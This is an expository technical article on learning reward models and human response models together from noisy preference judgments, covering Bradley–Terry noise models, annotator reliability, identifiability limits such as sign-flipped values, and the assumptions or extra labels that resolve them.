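# Joint learning of value functions and response models from noisy human feedback

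## What is learned: values and the way people answer

Developers often train AI systems on human judgments, such as which of two chatbot answers or two clips of a simulated robot is better. Each judgment depends on what the person values and on how they answer, including their slips, habits and uneven attention. Joint learning uses the same judgments to fit two models, one of the person's values and one of how they answer, adjusting both in small steps until together they predict the judgments well. Researchers hope that modeling people's errors well will give a more accurate estimate of what they want.

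Suppose a person independently compares answer A with answer B a hundred times and prefers A in 88 of the trials. A may be only slightly better and the person very careful, or A may be far better and the person inattentive for part of the session. Either way, the expected count is about 88, so we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

### The two models and how a program fits them

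The value model takes an outcome, such as a text or a video clip, and returns a number that is higher for outcomes people value more. Most papers call it a reward model or reward function. For chatbots, developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The response model takes those scores and returns the probability of each answer the person might give. "Response" here always means the person's answer, not the text a chatbot writes.

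A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply. Developers train the policy to get high scores from the value model, so mistakes in the value model can cause mistakes in the system's behaviour.

In joint learning, the value function scores the outcome itself. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, "value function" means the total reward the system can expect from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. A chess position one move from checkmate has a high value in that sense even if the position itself earns nothing. The two meanings overlap in practice. PPO, a common algorithm for training chatbots, maintains an estimate of expected future reward, called the "value function", alongside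 the learned reward model. TAMER, an early method for teaching agents, treated human feedback itself as a sample of expected future reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

To fit either model, a program usually measures success by the likelihood, which is the probability that the models assign to the answers people gave. The hundred trials contain 88 choices of A, so a model that predicts A 88% of the time gives them a higher likelihood than one that predicts A 70% of the time. Gradient descent, the standard way to search for better numbers, works out which small change to each number would improve the fit, makes that change, and repeats. If the value model starts with equal scores for A and B, it predicts 50 choices of A, which is 38 too few. The first step therefore raises A's score relative to B's in proportion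 to that shortfall. As the prediction approaches 88, the shortfall and the steps shrink toward zero.

### From scores to answers

The most common link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

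This formula is already a response model. It specifies how often a person errs at each size of gap, and its usual form assumes the same error rates for everyone. Liu and colleagues point out that standard reward modelling makes this assumption even though annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

One way to relax it is to add a rationality coefficient, β:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

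A person with a very high β almost always picks the higher-scoring option, a person with β = 0 answers at random, and a person with a negative β tends to pick the lower-scoring option. Because β multiplies the gap between the options' scores, doubling β and halving every gap leaves the predictions unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that β is therefore not identifiable (even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it) unless a known reward is available for calibration.

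Another way is to suppose that people form a preference by the Bradley–Terry rule but that the recorded label sometimes comes out reversed. The annotator reliability, η, is the probability that it comes out right:

P(A over B) = η σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) σ(r_B − r_A)

With η = 1 this is the plain Bradley–Terry model. With η = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and with η = 0 every label is backwards. The table gives the value gap implied by 88 choices in 100 under several assumptions about the person.

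| Assumed way of answering | Implied gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|
| β = 2, no label flips | 1.0 |
| β = 1, no label flips | 2.0 |
| β = 0.5, no label flips | 4.0 |
| β = 1, η = 0.95 | 2.5 |
| β = 1, η = 0.90 | 3.7 |
| β = −1, no label flips | −2.0 |

In the last row B is the better answer and the person reliably gets it backwards.

β and η are not interchangeable. As the gap grows, any positive β takes the prediction towards certainty, while η puts a ceiling on it: a person with η = 0.9 errs one time in ten even when the choice is obvious. So the formulas disagree about easy comparisons. Some recent data bear on this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge pairs of chatbot answers and then judge them again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where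 they had called it "slightly better". If every pair had the same odds and each judgment were an independent draw, 68% agreement would correspond to picking the favoured answer 80% of the time. The difference between the groups is in the direction that both formulas predict, but the percentages imply groups of only 46 and 29 comparisons, so chance could account for it. More striking is that people reversed about a quarter of their "much better" verdicts. That looks more like a ceiling than like errors that fade away with the gap, though the word "much" may itself have been a slip.

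### Random noise and systematic bias

With β above zero and η above one half, both formulas describe errors that pull choices towards 50–50 without favouring any kind of answer, so enough comparisons will still reveal the order of the options. Systematic bias instead pushes choices in a consistent direction. Suppose A always appears on the left of the screen, and the person gives whatever is on the left a bonus worth one point. Then a true gap of 1 yields the same 88%, and ten thousand more trials in the same layout would not change that. Swapping the sides would lower the figure to 50%.

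Researchers have built such effects into the response model. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) introduced Factor-BT, a model in which a worker sometimes compares the items and otherwise answers based on irrelevant features such as screen position or background design. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe a related model, BARP, which gives each evaluator a bias for or against items from a particular group and adds it to the score gap. In both models, someone has to list the suspect features beforehand. An unlisted bias can end up in the value model, where it looks like something people want.

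A more basic worry is that some answers may have no settled value behind them, whereas every formula above assumes a stable score that noise or bias then distorts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator in existing feedback datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was roughly a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

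### Origins in psychology, food tasting and crowdsourcing

The idea of inferring values from inconsistent choices goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone started from the fact that an observer shown the same two handwriting samples on different occasions will not always prefer the same one. He proposed that the impression each sample makes fluctuates around a typical level, and he used the proportion of choices to calculate the distance between the two typical levels. In his simplest case, if the observer prefers one sample 88% of the time, the distance is about 1.7. The unit is the spread of the observer's own impressions, so Thurstone's method measured differences in value relative to the observer's inconsistency.

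Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula in 1929, for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952 while working on taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the formula gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's model and that it usually fitted his data on food and consumer products. Where it did not fit, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

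One of the 1952 examples shows how differing tastes can look like noise. Two judges compared pork roasts from pigs raised on three diets, with five comparisons for each pair of diets. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts are 8, 12 and 10, which give almost no evidence of a preference among the diets (a chi-square of 1.07, where the usual threshold is 5.99). The corresponding test for disagreement between the judges gives about 8.5, which is above the same threshold. A program that fitted one value model to both judges would attribute most of this disagreement to carelessness, even though each judge may have had a clear and consistent taste. The same ambiguity arises on a larger scale in chatbot training. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an instruction-following project in which screened labellers agreed with one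 another about 73% of the time, a figure that does not separate errors from differences of opinion.

The idea of estimating people's errors along with the truth came from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates individual observers' error rates in patient records when nobody knows the correct entries. Its method, expectation–maximization (EM), alternates between estimating how probable each candidate answer is given the current error rates and refitting the error rates using those probabilities as weights. Each observer gets a confusion matrix, a table that lists the probability of each recorded label given each true label (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The table can show, for example, that an observer mistakes mild cases for severe ones but not the reverse. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent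 Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of table to people's judgments of chatbot answers.

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) combined this line of work with Bradley–Terry. Its Crowd-BT algorithm gives each paid online worker a separate η and fits the η values and the items' scores to the same comparisons. It alternates between improving the scores with η fixed and improving η with the scores fixed. Labels from a worker with η near 0.5 have almost no effect on the scores. The algorithm in effect reverses labels from a worker with η near 0, which makes them useful.

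The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so the starting point matters. Chen and colleagues advise starting every worker at η = 1 if one can assume, before any fitting, that workers are on average better than random. Otherwise they suggest first testing workers on a few questions with known answers.

Later methods modify this scheme. Shejole and colleagues give each worker a β between −1 and 1 in place of η, and rescale the scores after every round of EM so that scores and coefficients cannot drift in opposite directions. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns a reliability to each comparison. Because there are as many reliabilities as data points, the method could account for any answer it failed to predict by assigning it a low reliability. It therefore depends on a penalty and on the assumption that most comparisons are sound.

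### A response model fixed in advance

The work that brought human comparisons into modern deep learning did not estimate people's errors. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and robot simulations. The contractors picked the better clip, called a tie, or said that they could not compare the two. A neural network learned scores from these answers by the Bradley–Terry rule, with one amendment: the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Their reason was that people have some constant rate of error that does not vanish even when one clip is far better. The predicted probability then becomes

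P(A over B) = 0.9 σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05

which is the label-flip formula with η = 0.95 for everybody.

The amendment matters most for slips on easy questions. Suppose the value model scores A ten points above B and the contractor clicks B. The penalty for that label, the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, is 10 under plain Bradley–Terry and keeps growing with the gap. The amended formula caps the penalty at about 3, so a few stray clicks distort the scores much less.

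The assumed 10% rate of random answers is the same for every contractor and task, and training adjusts only the scores. If people actually answered at random 20% of the time, training would estimate true score gaps of 2 and 4 as roughly 1.6 and 2.6. The order would stay the same, but the larger gap would no longer be twice the smaller. This could change what a policy does when it must choose between a small chance of a very good result and a safe, middling one.

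Joint learning would estimate the error rate from the feedback instead of fixing it by hand. Whether that is an improvement depends on three questions. Can values be separated from answering habits using the feedback, given that some quite different combinations of the two predict exactly the same choices? Does training converge when the value model and the response model keep adjusting to each other? If it does, are the learned values the ones the designers intended?

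## Theory: why feedback alone cannot separate values from answering habits

When a person prefers answer A to answer B in 88 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 88 to 12, and their natural logarithm (the log-odds) is about 2. In the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient β, the log-odds equal β times the difference in reward between the two answers, β(r_A − r_B), and the feedback determines only this product.

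| β | r_A − r_B | Predicted choices of A | Answer that a system maximizing these values would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | A |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | A |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | B |

Comparing a thousand answers instead of two leaves the same freedom, because one β multiplies every gap.

### Scale and sign

The rows with β = 1 and β = 2 describe the same preferences in different units. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which behaviour is best. So the scale ambiguity is harmless as long as the system only picks the behaviour with the highest score.

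Changing the scale of the scores stops being harmless when a designer weighs them against a quantity in fixed units. Chatbot training usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving that penalty. A similar problem arises when adding up several people's scores, because someone whose scores are doubled counts twice as much.

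The row with β = −1 is a sign flip, which reverses both the values and the way of answering. A system that maximized the reversed values would pick the worst answer it could find, so this ambiguity is harmful in almost any use.

The label-flip formula has the same symmetry. With p for the probability that the person prefers A, it reads

P(recorded label is A) = pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)

Replacing p with 1 − p and η with 1 − η swaps the two terms without changing their sum. For example, η = 0.95 with p = 0.92 predicts 88% choices of A, and so does η = 0.05 with p = 0.08. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* rewrites the formula in a form equivalent to ½ + 2(η − ½)(p − ½) in the present notation. The replacements change the sign of both brackets, so their product stays the same.

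Unlike β, though, η does not trade off freely against the size of the gaps. Suppose people compare three answers, and let x, y and z be 2P − 1 for A over B, B over C, and A over C, where P is the choice rate. If neither x nor y is zero, a little algebra gives

(2η − 1)² = xy / ((x + y)/z − 1)

Choice rates of 68.5% for A over B, 68.5% for B over C and 80.5% for A over C imply that η is about 0.9 or about 0.1. The data determine (2η − 1)² but not the sign of 2η − 1. With η = 1, the first two rates would imply 82.5% for A over C instead of 80.5%, and detecting a difference that small takes thousands of comparisons.

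Identifying an individual reversed label is harder still. Suppose the true score gap d between two answers is known, and the label comparing them had a 50% chance of being reversed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the best possible guess about whether it was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 12% at a gap of 2 and 50% when the answers are equally good.

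### When the value model also learns a spread

Some value models give each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, so that they can represent disagreement about an answer separately from its average quality. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse the Gaussian version, a form of Thurstone's model in which the impression each answer makes follows a normal distribution with its own mean r and standard deviation s:

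P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the preference probabilities stay the same. For example, means of 1.66 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a preference probability of 88%, and so do means of 16.6 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

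The standard deviation affects the feedback only through its size relative to the gaps between the means, so a learned standard deviation of 10 is not evidence of strong disagreement. The ambiguity is worse with few answers. With three answers, four unknowns remain even after the zero point and the scale are fixed, and there are only three choice rates to estimate them from. Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding labels that rate answers one at a time.

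The Gaussian model has no sign flip only because a standard deviation must be positive. Its noise can obscure a preference but never reverse it, which amounts to assuming that β is above zero.

### Any values fit any behaviour

So far, the form of the response model was known and only its parameters had to be learned. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered the case where the form is also unknown. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases, so it is a response model in the most general sense. Their results also apply to clicking on the better of two answers, since this is one kind of behaviour.

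The observer in this set-up already knows the person's full policy π, including what they would do in situations that never came up. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward it receives. Someone who always clicks A might therefore value anything and click A out of habit.

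They then construct three degenerate pairs, each of which reproduces the behaviour exactly:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. Every slip is then exactly what the person wanted.
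- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. The person does the worst available thing at every step.

Regret is the usual measure of how much a system could lose by acting on the wrong pair. It is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies systems that see a distorted version of their true reward. If any reward and any distortion are possible, every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

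The proof also uses a sign flip. For each reward function with values between 0 and 1, Everitt and colleagues consider its reverse, one minus the reward, and a distortion that makes the two look identical to the system. Over 100 steps, a policy that earns G under one reward earns 100 − G under the other. Suppose the best policy would earn 90 under the original reward and the worst would earn 10. The system's regret is 90 − G if the original is true and G − 10 if the reverse is true. These add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

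A system can limit its worst-case loss to 40 only by aiming for a score midway between the best and the worst. If it commits to the original reward and the reverse is true, it loses the full 80. That may be why Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction, although the bound they quote guarantees only half the maximum. These are worst-case figures and don't measure how likely the reversed reward is. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) also thought this part added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and recommended emphasizing the argument about simplicity.

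### Preferring simpler explanations

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Applying a planner to a reward yields the policy, so a program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with a few extra instructions. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are close to the simplest compatible pairs. Negating both the planner and the reward takes only a short instruction, so the sign-flipped version of the correct pair is about as simple as the correct one.

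The argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong values also depends on the correct pair of value function and response model being noticeably more complex than the degenerate pairs. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A pair that matches human judgement has to specify the strength of each such bias, whereas the degenerate pairs contain almost no information about bias. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational, so someone has to make many further decisions to get from the behaviour to the "right" pair.

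These claims do not all have the same standing.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Any reward is compatible with any behaviour | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half the maximal regret | Proved as a worst case, if every reward and distortion is possible |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| The sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the original | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
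| The correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture |

The word "reasonable" matters because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if constructing the degenerate and negated pairs adds at most c to the length of the program, for some c that "we feel is intuitively low enough". Ordinary programming languages probably qualify, since negation and picking a maximum take a line or two, but this is a judgement rather than a theorem.

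The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The correct pair may well be complex, but the argument needs it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people really do produce their behaviour by something like flawed planning towards goals, that shortest program might contain the correct pair. The degenerate pairs, which are built from the program, would then be slightly longer. The proofs do not rule this out. The NeurIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, though the reply later seemed convincing to the reviewer.

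The sign-flip problem remains even if the conjecture is false. If the correct pair were the simplest, its negation would still be at most c longer, and in another reasonable language the negation might be the shorter of the two. Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner stays near the minimum when running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but using different degenerate pairs in different situations could divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

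### Why more observation does not help

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known that many rewards can explain the same actions. They can often resolve this ambiguity by watching the agent in more situations. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover an agent's reward up to scale and a constant, provided the agent behaves optimally in each one.

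*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that chooses noisily but by a known rule. An environment with 10 situations and 4 actions in each has 40 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the agent's behaviour provides only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor (the rate at which later rewards lose weight), determines the rewards up to a constant.

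Both results require knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions. When the planner is unknown, new environments do not resolve the ambiguity, because an arbitrary planner can do anything in each one. The sign flip also remains, because Armstrong and Mindermann define the negated planner as the one that does with −R whatever the original does with R. The two explanations therefore agree in every environment, including untried ones. Extra data did not come into Armstrong and Mindermann's argument because their observer knew the whole policy from the start.

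### Realistic response models

Nobody thinks a rater is an anti-greedy planner, and the methods in use consider only a narrow family of response models. How much ambiguity remains within that family?

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a model that multiplies score gaps by a positive or negative coefficient for each expert, equivalent to giving each person their own β. Each expert's choice rates determine the product of their coefficient and the gap. If two experts judge the same pair and the gap is not zero, dividing one product by the other gives the ratio of their coefficients. As long as such overlaps link all the experts, and comparisons link all the items, the choice rates determine every coefficient and score up to one overall multiplier and an additive constant. Setting the largest absolute coefficient to 1 fixes the multiplier's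 size but leaves its sign undetermined.

This reduces the ambiguity from "any values fit any behaviour" to a single yes-or-no question, though it is the question that matters most. If two experts have log-odds of 2 and −2 on the same pair, the data show that they answer in opposite directions but not which of them has it backwards. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. *RE-PO* (2025) includes a theorem that its method recovers each annotator's true reliability, but the theorem assumes a language model already calibrated to the true preferences, which supplies the correct direction from outside the feedback. The overlap condition can also fail in practice. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requiring it does not cover their own robot simulations, in which each expert judges a separate set of pairs.

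Assuming a positive β seems safe for a single person, since people mostly pick what they like, but it is less safe when the sign can vary by topic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a coefficient that varies with the circumstances and can be zero or negative, so a person may tend to prefer the lower-reward answer. Chatbot comparisons usually involve two answers to the same prompt, so they don't connect one prompt to another. If β could vary freely by prompt, the sign could flip separately for each one, and people's good judgement about recipes would not settle the sign for tax advice. Settling it would require assumptions about how values or β carry over between prompts.

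A sign flip can also be psychologically plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice is rational in both cases. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which reward she has, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

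Other ambiguities return if β can differ between comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets attention, which plays the role of β, vary between comparisons, and adds a default tendency towards one option. An even split between two answers can then mean that they are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. If the defaults are unconstrained, any set of values fits any choice rates. If the defaults are zero and attention cannot be negative, the choices show which answer in each compared pair is better, but give no information about how much better it is.

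Assuming equal attention everywhere gives a definite answer, but it may be wrong. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With uneven attention, people might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But when each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, so the fit ranks B first.

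The data in this example contain a sign that the model is wrong. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for A over B and B over C should add up to the log-odds for A over C, but they add up to 2.4 instead of 0.4. The data do not always reveal a wrong assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in economics in which a model with a wrong assumption fits people's behaviour perfectly, but its estimated rewards are wrong and its predictions for changed circumstances may also be wrong.

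## Theory: assumptions and extra labels that separate the two

Opposite values can predict the same choices, so any method that separates values from answering habits needs information or assumptions beyond the choices. These may be an assumption about people, a test whose answers the designers already know, a second kind of label, or a measurement such as how long each answer took. Whoever supplies them partly determines the learned values.

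### Judging what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, when observation alone cannot supply those beliefs. The gap that they fill is visible in the formula for the probability that a person with reward R behaves in the observed way, π:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

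Here P(p) is the prior probability of each planner, or way of turning rewards into behaviour, so observing the person cannot provide it. People regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which planners are likely.

One possible assumption is that people are at least weakly rational, meaning that by their own values they do no worse than someone choosing at random. In the Bradley–Terry model this rules out negative β, and with it the sign flip, but does not fix the scale. When the form of the response model is unknown, the assumption excludes only one of Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate explanations, that the person always does the worst thing. Someone who wants exactly what they do never errs, and someone who wants nothing cannot err, so both count as perfectly rational. A single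 choice labelled as a mistake rules out these two explanations but not the first.

| Explanation of the behaviour | Compatible with "people are at least weakly rational"? | Compatible with "this click was a mistake"? |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants nothing and acts by rote | Yes | No |
| The person wants exactly what they do | Yes | No |
| The person does the worst thing every time | No | Yes |

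Together, the two assumptions exclude all three, but they still allow a mixture, such as a person who slipped on the labelled click but chose exactly what they wanted every other time. To rule out such mixtures, a system has to generalize from labelled mistakes to unlabelled ones.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few statements are enough for the system to form general categories of preference, belief and bias that match ours. Someone tells it that a particular case of anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence a price) is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. In the pessimistic one, the three categories are too closely mixed for a few examples to separate. Racial bias, hindsight bias and anchoring seem quite different, and some biases may resemble preferences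 more than they resemble other biases. The system could easily mistake a racial bias for a preference about whom to live near, and labelled cases of anchoring would do little to correct that.

Even in an easy case, telling a bias from a taste takes a label beyond the observed behaviour. In *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019), a person watches a film scene, then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The person offers £1 after the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after the high number or the nuts. The prices are the same in both versions, but most of us would call the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts' effect a taste. *Three anchorings* places an effect of attitude between the two and treats it as debatable.

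The proposed way to separate preferences from biases requires information about the person's internal processing. One part of the mind, the modeller, selects the facts that matter and passes them to another part, the assessor, which returns a price. The assessor has also seen the film, so the wheel can affect the price directly. The normative assumption is that facts the modeller does not pass on are irrelevant to what the person values. A normal modeller passes on the nuts but not the wheel, so the wheel's effect on the price is a bias. An agent whose modeller passed on the wheel, and whose assessor responded to the nuts directly, would offer the same prices. Under the same assumption, the wheel's effect would then be a preference and the nuts' effect a bias.

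Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about their poker player, Alice. If she runs a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If the program estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. Inferring her goal from the program works only if the variable named "cards" really represents cards, and a brain has no named variables.

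Since nobody can inspect a chatbot rater in this way, practical assumptions have to concern things designers can see. *Normative assumptions* proposes that random numbers in relaxed settings are irrelevant to people's values, while publicly visible emotional reactions are very relevant. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests, among other things, assuming that regret is bad and that what people say and what they do should mostly imply the same values, with rules for when they conflict. Another idea is to compare what people do with what they approve of and treat any difference as bias. For example, people tend to approve of more patience than they show. The comparison would miss any bias that affects both actions and approval, such as undue respect for confident writing.

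### Tests with known rewards, and people who are nearly rational

Designers can also learn the response model first, on tasks where they already know the reward. If a game awards one more point for A than for B, and a player picks A in 88% of trials, then β = 2. The test also determines the sign of β, since a player who picked B 88% of the time would have β = −2. If the first player later picks one of two unfamiliar options 88% of the time, the implied reward gap is one point.

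The method assumes that the player wants the points and answers new questions the way they answered the test. If they concentrate less on the new task and their β there is only 1, the true gap is 2. The test should also be about as hard as the real task. At a gap of 4, someone with β = 1 is right 98% of the time and someone with β = 2 is right 99.97% of the time, so easy questions mostly measure slips and are weak evidence about close calls. For matters of taste, the designers have to decide which answers are right, and the response model then treats disagreement with the designers as error.

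A weaker assumption, which needs no test, is that people are close to noisily rational, as in the Bradley–Terry model with a positive β. The response model may depart from noisy rationality only as far as needed to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an anonymous 2019 conference submission that used both assumptions and call it a promising first try.

Assuming that a person is nearly rational settles the direction of their values, because someone who always chose the opposite of what they valued would be far from rational. It doesn't settle how much odd behaviour to count as error. The explanation closest to perfect rationality is always that the person wanted exactly what they did, so designers also have to limit how complicated the values can be.

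### Fixing one coefficient

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* builds its assumption into a formula for β, which depends on facts x about the context, such as the annotator's age:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

The designers choose the features ψ₀ and ψ, and training estimates the weights γ along with the value model. The weight on ψ₀ is fixed at 1.

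Fixing the weight on ψ₀(x) at 1 settles both the scale and the sign of the scores. Halving every score and doubling β would give a new β of 2ψ₀(x) + 2γ·ψ(x), where that weight is 2. Flipping the signs would make it −1.

Suppose ψ₀ is 1 for annotators who passed a qualification test and 0 for those who failed, and ψ is the reverse. Annotators who passed then have β = 1, and those who failed have β = γ. If the log-odds for A over B are 2 among those who passed and 1 among those who failed, the estimated gap is 2 and γ is 0.5.

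Suppose the test was badly designed, so that the people who pass it tend to pick the worse answer, with a true β of −1. The true gap is then −2, and the true β of those who failed is −0.5. These numbers predict exactly the same choices, so the model would fit perfectly but reverse every value. If the people who passed really have a β of 3, only the units are wrong. If they answer at random, the fit pushes the scores towards zero and γ towards plus or minus infinity, and the data don't favour either direction.

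The paper requires that ψ₀ not be zero everywhere, which is necessary but not quite sufficient. If ψ₀ is 1 for everybody and ψ consists of two indicators, one for experts and one for everyone else, the two weights can produce any pair of β values, including the reversed pair, and the whole ambiguity returns. So ψ₀ must also not be a weighted sum of the other features. The paper's convergence theorem guarantees that estimates starting near the true values approach them, so its further conditions must exclude such cases.

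A constant ψ₀ is probably the safest choice, provided the other features measure departures from the average. The average β is then 1, which assumes that people answer sensibly on the whole. The paper's simulation uses a riskier assumption. In it, x follows a bell curve centred on zero, ψ₀ is x itself, and the true β is x + x²/3 + x³/2, which is negative whenever x is. Half of the simulated annotators therefore tend to pick the worse answer, and simply counting answers could not identify which half. The model gets the direction right because the fixed weight on x is correct by construction.

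### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the zero point and the scale of their Gaussian model with labels that put one answer at a time into one of three classes, such as bad, normal and good. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, separate the classes, and the designers set their values. For an answer whose impression has mean r and standard deviation s, the probabilities of exceeding each threshold are

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s)

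Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers at which the normal distribution function Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s, and subtracting one from the other eliminates r:

z₁ − z₂ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/s

Solving for the two unknowns gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose an answer exceeds the thresholds −1 and 1 with probabilities 0.933 and 0.691. Then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 2/(1.5 − 0.5) = 2 and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.

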